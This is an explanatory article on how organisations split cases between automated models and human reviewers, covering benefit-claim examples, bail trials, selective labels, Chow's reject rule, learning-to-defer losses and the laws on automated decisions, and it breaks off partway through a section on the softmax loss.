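# Where to draw the line between automated decisions and human judgment

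## What it means to defer a case to a person

Many organisations let a computer system decide routine cases and pass the cases it cannot decide, or that they do not trust it to decide, to a person. Researchers call this handover deferral. The automated system, or model, may be a points score, a trained classifier or a language model. The person who takes over is the reviewer, and the rule that determines which cases go to the reviewer is the deferral boundary.

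For example, Canada's Employment Insurance programme, which mainly pays people who have lost their jobs, processed 3.2 million claims in the year to March 2025. Each claim relies on a record of employment, a form in which the employer sets out the claimant's work history. According to the Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, the administration chapter of its annual Employment Insurance report, automatic processing stops when the software detects a free-text comment from the employer, and an officer has to read it. Employers added comments to about 920,000 records that year. Since 2020, an AI model has read some of these comments in place of officers. In 2024-25 it handled 51.3% of them, with an accuracy that the government puts at 99.6%, and officers read the rest.

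That accuracy figure covers only the model. Anyone deciding where to put the line also needs to know whether officers read the other half of the comments better than the model would have.

It is harder to tell how many claims go through without an officer. The Government of Canada's *Annex 4* gives 70.8% for 2024-25, but this counts claims that software processed "partially or fully", so officers worked on some of them. The share was 88.9% in 2020-21, when temporary pandemic measures had simplified the rules, and fell to 70.8% in 2022-23, after the measures ended. A change in the benefit rules can greatly change how many claims are automated, even if the model stays the same.

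Scotland has a cleaner rule for Scottish Child Payment, a benefit for low-income families: it automates only decisions in the applicant's favour. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, a computer checks each application against the award criteria and makes the award if the application meets them. If it does not, a case worker assesses it by hand, so every refusal comes from a person. *Scottish Child Payment to March 2025* (2025) reports that Social Security Scotland, the agency in charge, processed 43,820 applications in 2024-25, authorising 71% and denying 28%. If the rule held all year, the computer cannot have decided more than 71% of them. The true share may well be lower, because when the agency introduced automatic processing in November 2022, it left out people who applied for several benefits on one form, according to its *Scottish Child Payment* statistics for that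 year.

### Four arrangements

Scotland's rule is a case of deferral, which discussions of automated decisions often run together with three other arrangements.

The simplest arrangement is full automation, where the model decides every case. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) imagine an online platform that starts with full automation, removing hate speech by machine, and then switches to deferral by sending a small share of posts to people. They describe a deferring system with three functions: a predictor *f*, a human expert *h*, and a policy *g* that equals 0 when the model decides a case alone and 1 when the human makes the final decision. Other researchers, including Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, call *g* the rejector.

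Under an advice arrangement, the model produces a score or recommendation on every case and a person makes every decision. American bail hearings often work like this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge ruled at every hearing but saw a risk assessment tool's recommendation at only some of them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a more limited version. Its tool matches the health condition that a benefit claimant types in with the closest entry on a central list, and an official then reviews the case and decides on the award. GB News reported the department's own figures of 42,500 hours saved across 780,000 cases, or a little over three minutes a case.

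The last arrangement reverses the default, so the model's decision takes effect unless a person overrides it or hears an appeal. Canada's claimants can ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to the Social Security Tribunal, whose General Division received 3,908 Employment Insurance appeals in 2024-25, about one for every 800 claims processed. Those appeals concern officers' decisions as well as automatic ones, but they still show the weakness of relying on appeals. A case reaches a person only when somebody complains, and few people complain about a payment they should not have received.

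The word "override" causes some of the confusion. Researchers also use it when a judge departs from a recommendation, even though nothing happens at a bail hearing until the judge rules.

| Arrangement | Who settles the case | Evidence that concerns it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The model, always | Comparisons of statistical rules with experts, in the line of the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which set the model alone against the person alone |
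| Deferral | The model for some cases, a reviewer for the others | Theory of the optimal boundary; methods for training a rejector; simulations and trials of routing in medicine; records of AI agents that stop to ask |
| Advice | A person, always | Most laboratory experiments; court records of judges who receive risk scores |
| Override or appeal | The model, unless a person steps in | Records of public services; records of users who interrupt AI agents |

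Findings do not carry over easily from one row to another. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier face-matching experiments in which people who received an AI system's prediction as advice never beat the system's accuracy. Someone who receives only the pairs of faces that are hard for the system, perhaps without seeing its answer, has a different task and might do better or worse.

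### Terms

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without a reviewer. If the model decides 60 of 100 applications and reviewers decide the other 40, coverage is 60%.

The exception rate is the share of cases that leave the automatic path. It is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts deferrals or overrides. In the example just given, the deferral rate is 40%. In the Dane County trial, judges who saw the tool's recommendation departed from it in 232 of 948 cases, an override rate of 24.5%. At hearings without a recommendation, the ruling differed from what the tool would have advised in 30.1% of cases. This is a rate of disagreement, not override, because the judges had not seen the tool's advice.

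A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be valid should turn out to be valid. A rule that defers every claim rated below 80% to a person works as intended only if the model is well calibrated.

Private information is information available to the reviewer but not to the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail, uses *X* for the facts available to both judge and algorithm and *V* for those available only to the judge, such as a defendant's mental health or financial resources. *V* is much of the reason to defer cases to a person. As Mou and colleagues observe, an expert with private information could outperform even the best classifier that anyone could build from the recorded data. But reviewers don't always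 use private information well, and Angelova and colleagues found that for many judges it added mostly noise.

Complementarity means that people and a model together do better than either would alone. A radiologist and a model that miss different tumours could achieve this. In the face-matching experiments, people and the model did not do better together than either did alone.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a model's output without enough checking. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a tool for distinguishing types of liver cancer. Pathologists became more accurate when the tool was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect from automation bias. The risk arises mostly when people see the model's output as advice. A reviewer who never sees the model's answer cannot rely on it, though knowing that the case was deferred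 may still influence the reviewer's judgment.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

To judge either the model or the reviewer, someone has to know how cases turned out, but the decision itself often prevents this. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The label is the true outcome, and earlier human decisions determine which cases have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that judges often set a bail amount, so outcomes are also missing for defendants who cannot pay it.

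When people decide cases using information that isn't recorded, a model trained on the outcomes can misjudge risk. Suppose judges detain most defendants with a certain criminal record and release only the few who seem reliable in the courtroom. Most of those few return to court. A model trained on released defendants then learns that people with this record rarely abscond, and it rates the detained majority as safe because the data don't include the judges' impressions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) treats this missing information as the central obstacle, in lending as well as in bail.

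De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail even when the data record everything the judge saw. A common correction gives extra weight to the kinds of defendant who are rare among those released, but if judges have detained every defendant of some kind, the released group has none to weight. Systems that learn to defer may be affected more than most. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations in which outcomes are known only for the cases a person chose to take up, as at real child-maltreatment hotlines, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Every method that learned from those outcomes got worse under this restriction, and an early learning-to-defer model got worse by a particularly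 wide margin.

Evaluation is hard for a related reason. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company whose officers approved or refused each application. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Such data alone can show whether a model is right to be stricter than people, but not whether it is right to be more lenient.

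The size of the resulting uncertainty has a simple formula. Write *D* = 1 when the person takes the strict decision, *A* = 1 when the model would take it, and ℓ for the cost of needless strictness relative to mistaken leniency. With nothing else to go on, the difference in error cost between model and person can lie anywhere in a range of width

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(*D* = 1, *A* = 0).

In the Dane County hearings without a recommendation, the judge required cash bail against what the tool would have advised in 9.4% of cases. The tool was wrong about the arrestees in those cases who would have misbehaved on release, and the judge was wrong about the rest. Because we don't know how many fall into each group, the difference between the tool's and the judge's error rates is uncertain by 18.8 percentage points if both errors count equally, even before accounting for sampling error.

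A randomised trial can narrow this range, and it gives an exact comparison between judges with the recommendation and judges without it. Random assignment makes the two groups of arrestees alike, so each contains the same share of people who would behave well if released. If one group has fewer well-behaved people among those released, it must have more of them among those who had to post cash bail. This reasoning holds only if the recommendation affects arrestees solely through the judge's ruling. It does not extend to a model acting alone, for which Ben-Michael and colleagues can offer only bounds. Researchers who want an exact figure from ordinary records have to assume more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among people with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to how they would behave, and that judges released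 some people in every such group. The first assumption fails when a judge acts on information missing from the records.

### The test for a deferral boundary

A boundary between automated and human decisions is good only if the deferred cases turn out better than they would have under the model's own decisions, by enough to justify the reviewer's time. Most of the figures that organisations publish about their systems do not measure this.

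Palomba and colleagues put the first half of the question into a formula. For a deferred case *i* with true answer *y*, the effect of deferring is

τᵢ = 1{*h*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ} − 1{*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ},

where each bracket counts 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is not. The effect is +1 when the reviewer corrects an error that the model would have made, −1 when the reviewer spoils a decision that the model would have got right, and 0 otherwise. The average over all deferred cases is the reviewer's accuracy minus the model's on those same cases.

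Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims and its model defers 1,000 to reviewers. The reviewers decide 760 of these correctly, and the model would have decided 700 correctly. Deferral therefore adds 60 correct decisions, but the reviewers might have corrected 60 of the model's errors and introduced none, or corrected 200 and introduced 140. At fifteen minutes each, the reviews take 250 hours, or a little over four hours for each additional correct decision. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, and to whom. D'Amour notes that in lending, a bad loan hurts the lender while a needless refusal hurts the applicant, so an average that counts the two errors equally may suit neither. Reviewers' time also has other uses. Canada aims to finish 80% of Employment Insurance reconsiderations within 30 days, but in 2024-25 it finished only 25.3% in that time.

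The model might be 97% accurate on the 9,000 claims it kept, but the gap between that and the reviewers' 76% would show only that the deferred claims were harder.

Comparing a person's decisions on deferred cases with the model's decisions on the same cases is often easy, because an office that stores its deferred claims can run the model on them later. Learning how a doctor would have diagnosed the patients the model handled is harder, because the doctor has to see them too. For such situations, and for those in which a system's owner will not release the model's answers on deferred cases, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity. Most deferring systems score each case for how much a reviewer is likely to help and defer everything above a threshold. Cases just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, so the difference in accuracy between them estimates the effect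 of deferral at that point. The method gives no information about cases far from the threshold, but it covers the cases that would be reassigned if the threshold moved slightly.

Both methods need the true answer *y*, which can be missing because of selective labels. When a case worker refuses a deferred claim and the claimant does not appeal, the office records the decision but may never learn whether it was right.

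## Theory of where the boundary should sit

An organisation can compare its reviewers with its model after a batch of cases has been processed and see whether deferral helped. But the system has to decide whether to defer each case before anyone knows the right answer, using only probabilities. The theory of how to make that decision began with machines that read printed text.

### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a character-reading machine should identify a character and when it should reject the character as unreadable. He published a second paper in 1970, and Agrawala reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

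Suppose a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. Let *m* be the probability that the machine's most likely reading is right. Naming the character then has an expected cost of 1 − *m*, while rejecting it costs *c* whatever the character is. The machine should therefore reject when

1 − *m* > *c*,

that is, when the chance of error exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an error costs £50 to put right and a rejection takes £5 of a clerk's time, *c* is 0.1, and the machine should reject every character on which it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

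When there are two possible answers, the rule creates a middle band of probabilities where the machine abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same answer as 0.96, so the estimates only have to fall on the correct side of each cut-off. If *c* is above 0.5, the band disappears, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

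Chow's 1970 paper derives how errors trade off against rejections. Write *E* for the share of all cases that end in error, *R* for the share rejected, and *t* for the chance of error above which the machine rejects. Then

d*E*/d*R* = −*t*.

Rejecting another 100 characters prevents about 30 errors at a threshold of 30%, but only about five at a threshold of 5%. Removing the last few errors therefore takes many rejections.

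Adding up these small steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. This would be very useful where selective labels hide the outcomes, but it works only if the model is well calibrated, which selective labels also make hard to check.

One of Chow's examples shows how abruptly the boundary can move. Two equally common classes produce measurements that partly overlap. Anywhere in the overlap, one class is twice as likely as the other, so the chance of error is one third. The overlap contains 37.5% of all cases. If a rejection is less than a third as bad as an error, the machine should reject all of these cases, and it makes no mistakes. If it is more than a third as bad, the machine should reject none of them and will get 12.5% of all cases wrong. Real caseloads rarely have so many cases with exactly the same chance of error, but a small change in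 how bad a rejection is relative to an error can still move many similar cases across the boundary.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### The deferral rule

Chow's rule does not account for what happens to a case after the machine rejects it. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that a fixed cost amounts to assuming an expert whose accuracy is known and never varies. Setting *c* at 0.2, for example, assumes a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Real reviewers are much better at some cases than at others.

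Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule for that situation. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's chance of being right on a case with recorded facts *x*, and *r*(*x*) the reviewer's chance. The case adds 1 − *m*(*x*) to the expected number of errors if the model decides it, and 1 − *r*(*x*) if the reviewer does. Each case contributes separately to the total, so the best boundary simply takes the smaller figure every time. It defers when

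*r*(*x*) ≥ *m*(*x*).

A benefit office might handle three equally common types of claim. Renewals are easy for everybody. Claims from self-employed people depend on future earnings, which nobody predicts well. Housing claims often depend on the tenancy, which a reviewer can check by ringing the landlord.

| Type of claim | Model's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
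| Renewal | 97% | 92% | −5 points |
| Self-employment | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Housing | 80% | 95% | +15 points |

If an office sends the reviewer the claims its model is least sure about, it will send the self-employment claims. This boundary is the worst of the five below, and it does worse than either the model or the reviewer alone.

| Claims deferred | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 79.0% |
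| All (reviewer alone) | 80.7% |
| Self-employment only | 77.3% |
| Self-employment and housing | 82.3% |
| Housing only | 84.0% |

No setting of Chow's threshold reaches 84.0%. With *c* between 0.2 and 0.4, the rule defers only the self-employment claims. Lowering *c* below 0.2 makes it defer the housing claims as well. The model's confidence is perfectly accurate in this example, but it measures how hard a claim is for the model, and self-employment claims are even harder for the reviewer.

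Review also costs something. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a charge *c*(*x*) on each deferred case, which changes the rule to defer when *r*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) ≥ *c*(*x*). Deferring a housing claim prevents 0.15 errors on average, so if a wrong decision does £200 of harm, reviewing a claim is worth up to £30.

Errors often differ in how much harm they do, so a less accurate decision-maker can do less harm overall. Suppose that paying an invalid claim does 1 unit of harm and refusing a valid one does 5. Take 100 claims, each with a 10% chance of being valid. The model refuses them all and makes 10 errors, which do 50 units of harm. A reviewer wrongly refuses 2 valid claims and wrongly pays 15 invalid ones, which does 10 + 15 = 25 units. The reviewer does half the harm despite being 83% accurate against the model's 90%. The model should therefore defer to the reviewer when its expected harm exceeds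 the reviewer's by more than the cost of the review. This is one argument for Scotland's practice of sending every refusal of Scottish Child Payment to a case worker, although it fails if case workers are no better than the computer at spotting valid claims.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so any real system will misroute some cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies a small model that hands cases to a second one. It shows that, apart from any penalty for the handover itself, misrouting a case raises the chance of error by the difference between the two deciders' chances of error. Sending a renewal to a reviewer adds 5 percentage points, while leaving a housing claim with the model adds 15. An office should focus on finding the cases where this difference is large, and it can tolerate mistakes where the two are nearly equal.

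The boundary must also be set using the accuracy of the individual reviewer who will take the case. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that using the experts' average prediction gives a biased estimate of the loss whenever experts disagree. For example, if a claimant's monthly costs are £500 and two officers estimate £400 and £600, their average is exactly right, but whichever officer takes the case will be £100 out.

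### When there are too few reviewers

So far the office has been able to defer every case it wanted to. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, start instead from a fixed amount of human effort, *B*. They choose a set of cases *S* for the algorithm and a set *T* for people, along with the effort *k*ₓ that each case in *T* receives, so as to minimise

Σ *g*(*x*) over *S* + Σ *f*(*x*, *k*ₓ) over *T*, with Σ *k*ₓ ≤ *B*.

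Here *g* is the algorithm's error on a case, and *f* is the human error after a given amount of effort. If every case in *T* gets the same effort, the solution is to rank cases by the human error minus the algorithm's error and give people the cases where this difference is lowest.

Raghu and colleagues tested dividing work between doctors and an algorithm on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. The error rate was about 5.5% when doctors worked alone, about 4% when the algorithm graded every image, and about 3.5% when the images were divided between them. Doctors had a lower chance of error than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images, so assigning them those images explains only part of the gain. The division also freed doctors' time, so more of them could look at each remaining image.

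Ranking the images by the algorithm's uncertainty also beat both the doctors alone and the algorithm alone, but it gained less than ranking by predicted human and algorithmic error. Uncertainty can therefore be a useful guide where doctors do relatively well on the images that are hard for the algorithm. The benefit office is an example where people do not do relatively well on the algorithm's hard cases.

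Many people consider a machine's error worse than a person's. In the same data, the algorithm made no errors on the 35% of images that Raghu and colleagues selected using its uncertainty alone, or on the 44% they selected using predicted errors. Even someone who considered a machine's error a hundred times worse than a doctor's could leave those images to the algorithm. This assumes that the algorithm will also make no errors on similar images in future, which no finite test can guarantee.

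Okati and colleagues prove the general form of the capacity rule. If reviewers can take at most a share *b* of cases, the best policy defers a case when the expected gain from review exceeds a threshold *t*, set so that deferrals fit within *b*. If reviewers have time to spare, *t* is zero and the ordinary deferral rule applies. Otherwise, *t* is the value of one more review, which a manager can compare with the cost of hiring.

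Suppose the benefit office receives 3,000 claims a week, 1,000 of each type, and its reviewers can handle 1,000. They take all the housing claims. Half of these involve private tenancies, on which the model is 75% accurate, and half involve council tenancies, on which it is 85% accurate. Reviewers are 95% accurate on both, so deferring to them improves accuracy by 20 percentage points on private tenancies and 10 on council tenancies.

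Then half the reviewers leave, so the office can review only 500 claims and the threshold rises from zero to 10 points. The office returns the council tenancies to the model, even though reviewers would still decide them better. Overall accuracy falls from 84.0% to 82.3%, or 50 more wrong decisions a week. If the office had instead returned a random half of the housing claims, accuracy would have fallen to 81.5%. The boundary has moved a long way, although the model, the claims and the remaining reviewers' skill are unchanged.

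An office that ranked claims by the model's uncertainty would defer the self-employment claims to its reviewers, and losing half of those reviewers would raise its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.2%.

The remaining reviewers could instead keep all 1,000 housing claims and spend half as long on each. This is better than sending the council tenancies back only if the reviewers stay more than 90% accurate at that speed. An office can find out by timing its reviewers and checking their decisions, and the result may matter more than any refinement of the model.

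A fixed weekly limit is still a simplification, since reviewers may be idle on Monday and overwhelmed on Thursday. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that when expert capacity is limited, the cost of a deferral depends on the current state of the system, so the same claim might deserve a review on one day and not on another. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) separates staffing limits from spending limits. A system with only a total budget can send everything to one cheap and capable model, whereas a limit on each person's workload forces it to spread the cases. The system also has to learn who is good at what while it is running, a problem that most earlier work avoided by measuring expertise beforehand.

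### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these rules need an estimate of how well the reviewer does on each kind of case. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no rule based on confidence can safely replace that estimate, such as letting either the reviewer or the automated system decide, depending on which is more confident.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, with success measured by the share of correct answers. Two or more perfectly calibrated agents, human or machine, each state a probability. A collaboration strategy is any fixed, non-random rule that produces an answer from those probabilities alone. They call a strategy reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate agent, whatever the mix of cases. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. Yet every reliable strategy follows the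 same agent all the time, except possibly when another agent is completely certain.

A small example shows how confidence misleads. Suppose three of twelve claims are valid. The model cannot distinguish the valid claims from two of the invalid ones, so it gives all five a 60% chance of being valid. The reviewer cannot distinguish the valid claims from the other seven invalid ones, so she gives all ten a 30% chance. Both are certain that their remaining claims are invalid.

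| Claims | Truth | Model's probability of "valid" | Reviewer's probability of "valid" | Answer of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Valid | 60% | 30% | Invalid (wrong) |
| 2 | Invalid | 60% | 0% | Invalid (right) |
| 7 | Invalid | 0% | 30% | Invalid (right) |

Both are calibrated, because three of the five claims the model rated 60% likely to be valid are valid, and so are three of the ten the reviewer rated 30%. Suppose there are twelve more claims of the same kind, with the roles swapped. The model and the reviewer, each working alone, get 19 of the 24 claims right, or 79.2%. Following whichever of the two is more confident gets 18 right, or 75%.

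The reviewer's 30% is correct as an average over the ten claims, but the claims among them that the model rates at 60% are all valid. Calibration describes each agent separately, and it can fail when both probabilities are considered together. This can happen with any probability short of certainty, even 95%. It can't happen with certainty, because if every claim that an agent rates at 0% is invalid, those claims are invalid whatever probability another agent gives them.

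This leaves one safe way to collaborate, in which one agent decides and the other overrides it only when certain. In the example, with the model in charge, the reviewer corrects two of its five errors and adds none, which gives 21 right out of 24, or 87.5%. This condition is hard to meet in practice, because "certain" has to mean never wrong, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong. An office could come close by limiting overrides to errors that anyone can verify, such as when the model refused a claim because it misread a date of birth.

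The theorem is about what collaboration can guarantee, and it doesn't show that collaboration usually fails. It also doesn't cover systems that learn from joint records of what the model predicted, what the reviewer predicted and how the case turned out. With such records, an office would soon notice that "60% from one and 30% from the other" always means a valid claim in this example, and it could get all 24 right. Without them it can't know, because in another office the same pair of figures might always mean an invalid claim. Collaboration can also work when errors are independent, as when a jury's majority is more accurate than its members, but nobody can count on a person and a model making independent errors. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers. The result does not hold for every measure of success, since averaging the probabilities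 never gives a larger squared error than the worse agent's.

Doing better than the one safe strategy therefore requires data on both the model and the reviewer for the same kinds of case. Methods for training a rejector also need such data.

### What the rejector cannot see

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a limit of such data in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They start from the fact that calibration comes in degrees. A forecaster who gives every claim a 70% chance of being valid, because 70% of claims are, is calibrated but knows nothing about individual claims. A forecaster who sorts claims into many small groups and correctly estimates the share of valid claims in each is calibrated in a much more useful way. An expert's skill can be described by how fine those groups are.

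Nalisnick and colleagues first examine systems that merge the model's prediction and the person's into one. The merged prediction can keep the model's fine distinctions but generally loses the person's, because the person gives only an answer, such as "valid", without the probability behind it. In a simulation with an ideal merging rule, the merged predictions matched the true frequencies exactly within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, they were off by an average of 9 percentage points when the person and the model had related information, and by 14 when their information was independent.

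Improving the model does not always help a team that combines its predictions with a person's. On a set of everyday images that 145 people had classified, a standard way of merging the predictions never did best with the best-calibrated model. The method treats the person and the model as independent sources of evidence, so when both rely on the same features of the image, it counts the same evidence twice. In a test on skin lesions, a simulated expert used only facts such as the patient's age and sex, while the model used only the image. There, the best-calibrated model did produce the best combined predictions.

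Deferral avoids the loss because whoever takes the case decides it alone. But the rejector then has the difficult task of identifying the cases where the person is better. The more fine-grained the person's expertise, the more detailed the rejector's model of it must be. A rejector that modeled the expert perfectly might contain so much of the expert's knowledge that the office no longer needed the expert.

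When the reviewer has private information, even the best rejector can fail to defer cases that the reviewer would judge better. Suppose the model is 80% accurate on a certain type of claim. The reviewer is 95% accurate if the claimant has phoned to explain the circumstances, as half of them do, and 60% accurate otherwise. The rejector cannot see who has phoned. Because the reviewer averages 77.5%, the rejector correctly leaves all these claims to the model and gets 80%. Deferring only the claimants who phoned would get 87.5%. Recording whether the claimant has phoned would close this gap, as would letting reviewers pull such claims out of the automatic path, but more training data on the facts already recorded would not.

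This weakens the case for letting the model's side alone draw the boundary, because the rejector lacks the facts that can make a reviewer useful. The loss disappears only if those facts never change whether the model or the reviewer is better.

### Reasons that accuracy does not measure

Under the theory so far, no cases would go to a person if the model were more accurate on every type of case. The theory also relies on average results to compare decisions, which the computer scientist Benjamin Recht argues favours statistical rules from the start. And many people would object to losing a benefit or a job without anyone listening to them, however accurate the decision.

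A hearing often brings out facts that are missing from the file, and that benefit is already included in the deferral rule as a gain in accuracy. But a hearing can also matter when it doesn't change the outcome, because the person has put their case to someone who had the power to decide otherwise. Accountability is another reason to have a person decide. An official can explain a decision to a tribunal and be disciplined for a careless one, but when a model decides, it may be unclear whether the supplier, the manager or the person who chose the threshold should answer for a mistake.

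In principle the formula could include these reasons as a bonus for human decisions, but there is no agreed figure for it. The bonus would also depend on different factors from the rest of the formula. A claimant's interest in being heard grows with what they stand to lose and has little to do with how uncertain the model is. A boundary based on that interest would send serious refusals to human decision-makers, including refusals on which the model is nearly always right.

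European law protects this interest mainly by giving people rights after an automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having someone approve the score.

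Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions in most circumstances, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, contest it and have a person intervene. A decision is exempt from these rules only if a person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

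The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The amended timetable determines when they apply.

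None of these laws requires an organisation to measure whether its reviewers decide better than its model. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, considers this a serious flaw. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that such policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. Green argued that requiring human oversight then does harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system that it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the official who reviews the algorithm's output gets the blame. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system starts.

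Defenders of human review can answer that much of this evidence comes from people who received an algorithm's advice on every case, and may not hold for reviewers who decide selected cases themselves. That is a reason to test such reviewers, as Green's proposal would require. A stronger reply is that the right to be heard does not depend on making decisions more accurate, but this justifies only reviews in which the official has the time and authority to change the outcome. An official who approves hundreds of refusals a day gives claimants neither a hearing nor a better decision. Defenders can also reply that public review before launch examines the system as a whole, and cannot help a claimant whose circumstances nobody foresaw. That claimant still needs a person to appeal to, even if the agency has met all of Green's conditions.

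## Learning the boundary from data

The deferral rule compares the model's chance of being right on a case with the reviewer's. An office knows neither figure in advance, so it has to estimate both from past cases.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest method estimates only the model's chance of being right. A classifier, a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, usually gives each answer a probability. The office treats the highest probability as the model's confidence and sends every case below some threshold to a person. To set the threshold, the office runs the model on cases kept out of training. If it has 1,000 such cases and wants the model to decide 90% of them, it sorts them by confidence and puts the threshold just above the hundredth lowest.

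Like Chow's rule, this procedure does not account for the reviewer's accuracy, so the office would get the same boundary if it replaced an experienced officer with someone who guessed at random.

Raghu and colleagues filled this gap in their retina study by also predicting doctors' errors. Comparing the two predictions requires records of the reviewer's past decisions, but the office can keep its existing model. Hospitals using CoDoC, a similar medical system, can also keep theirs.

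The remaining weakness is that the office trained the classifier as though it would decide every case. Suppose the classifier is a points score. Savings count heavily in a renewal but hardly matter in a housing claim, so a single set of points suits neither. If a reviewer is going to decide the housing claims anyway, the office should fit the points to renewals alone. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 datasets with two groups of cases, one of which the reviewer handled as well as anyone could. A system that took the reviewer into account during training was, on average, 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that compared separately trained predictions.

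### One loss for the classifier and the rejector

David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which trains the classifier and the rejector together. Training a model means lowering its average loss, a number that measures how badly it did on each case. As before, let *f* be the classifier's answer, *h* the reviewer's answer and *y* the true one, and let *g* be 1 if the rejector defers and 0 if it does not. If all errors count equally, the loss on one case is

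(1 − *g*) × 1{*f* ≠ *y*} + *g* × 1{*h* ≠ *y*}.

An error counts only if whoever decides the case makes it. If the classifier is wrong but the rejector sends the case to a reviewer who gets it right, the case doesn't count as an error.

The usual training methods cannot minimise this loss directly. They change the model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. But a small change in the weights usually alters no decision, so the number of errors stays the same and the method has no direction to follow. When a decision does change, the loss jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

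Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice to defer with a probability, which they used to weight the classifier's loss against the human reviewer's. Mozannar and Sontag show that a version of this approach for problems with more than two possible answers can go wrong even with unlimited data. In their image test, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed constant. For example, a classifier that gives the right answer a 99% probability on every training case has a loss of about 0.01. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time has a loss of 0.05, so the system never defers, even if the classifier gets only 90% of new cases right.

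### The softmax loss

Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more answer. For a benefit claim, the network produces three scores, for "valid", "invalid" and "defer", and the system takes whichever is highest. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of answer *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ),

where *s*ₖ is its score and the sum runs over all the scores. The loss on one case is

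−log *p*(true answer) − 1{*h* = *y*} × log *p*(defer).

The first term applies to every case and rewards a high share for the true answer. The second applies only when the reviewer was right and rewards a high share for "defer". When the reviewer was wrong, raising the share of the true answer tends to lower the share of "defer", because the shares add up to 1.

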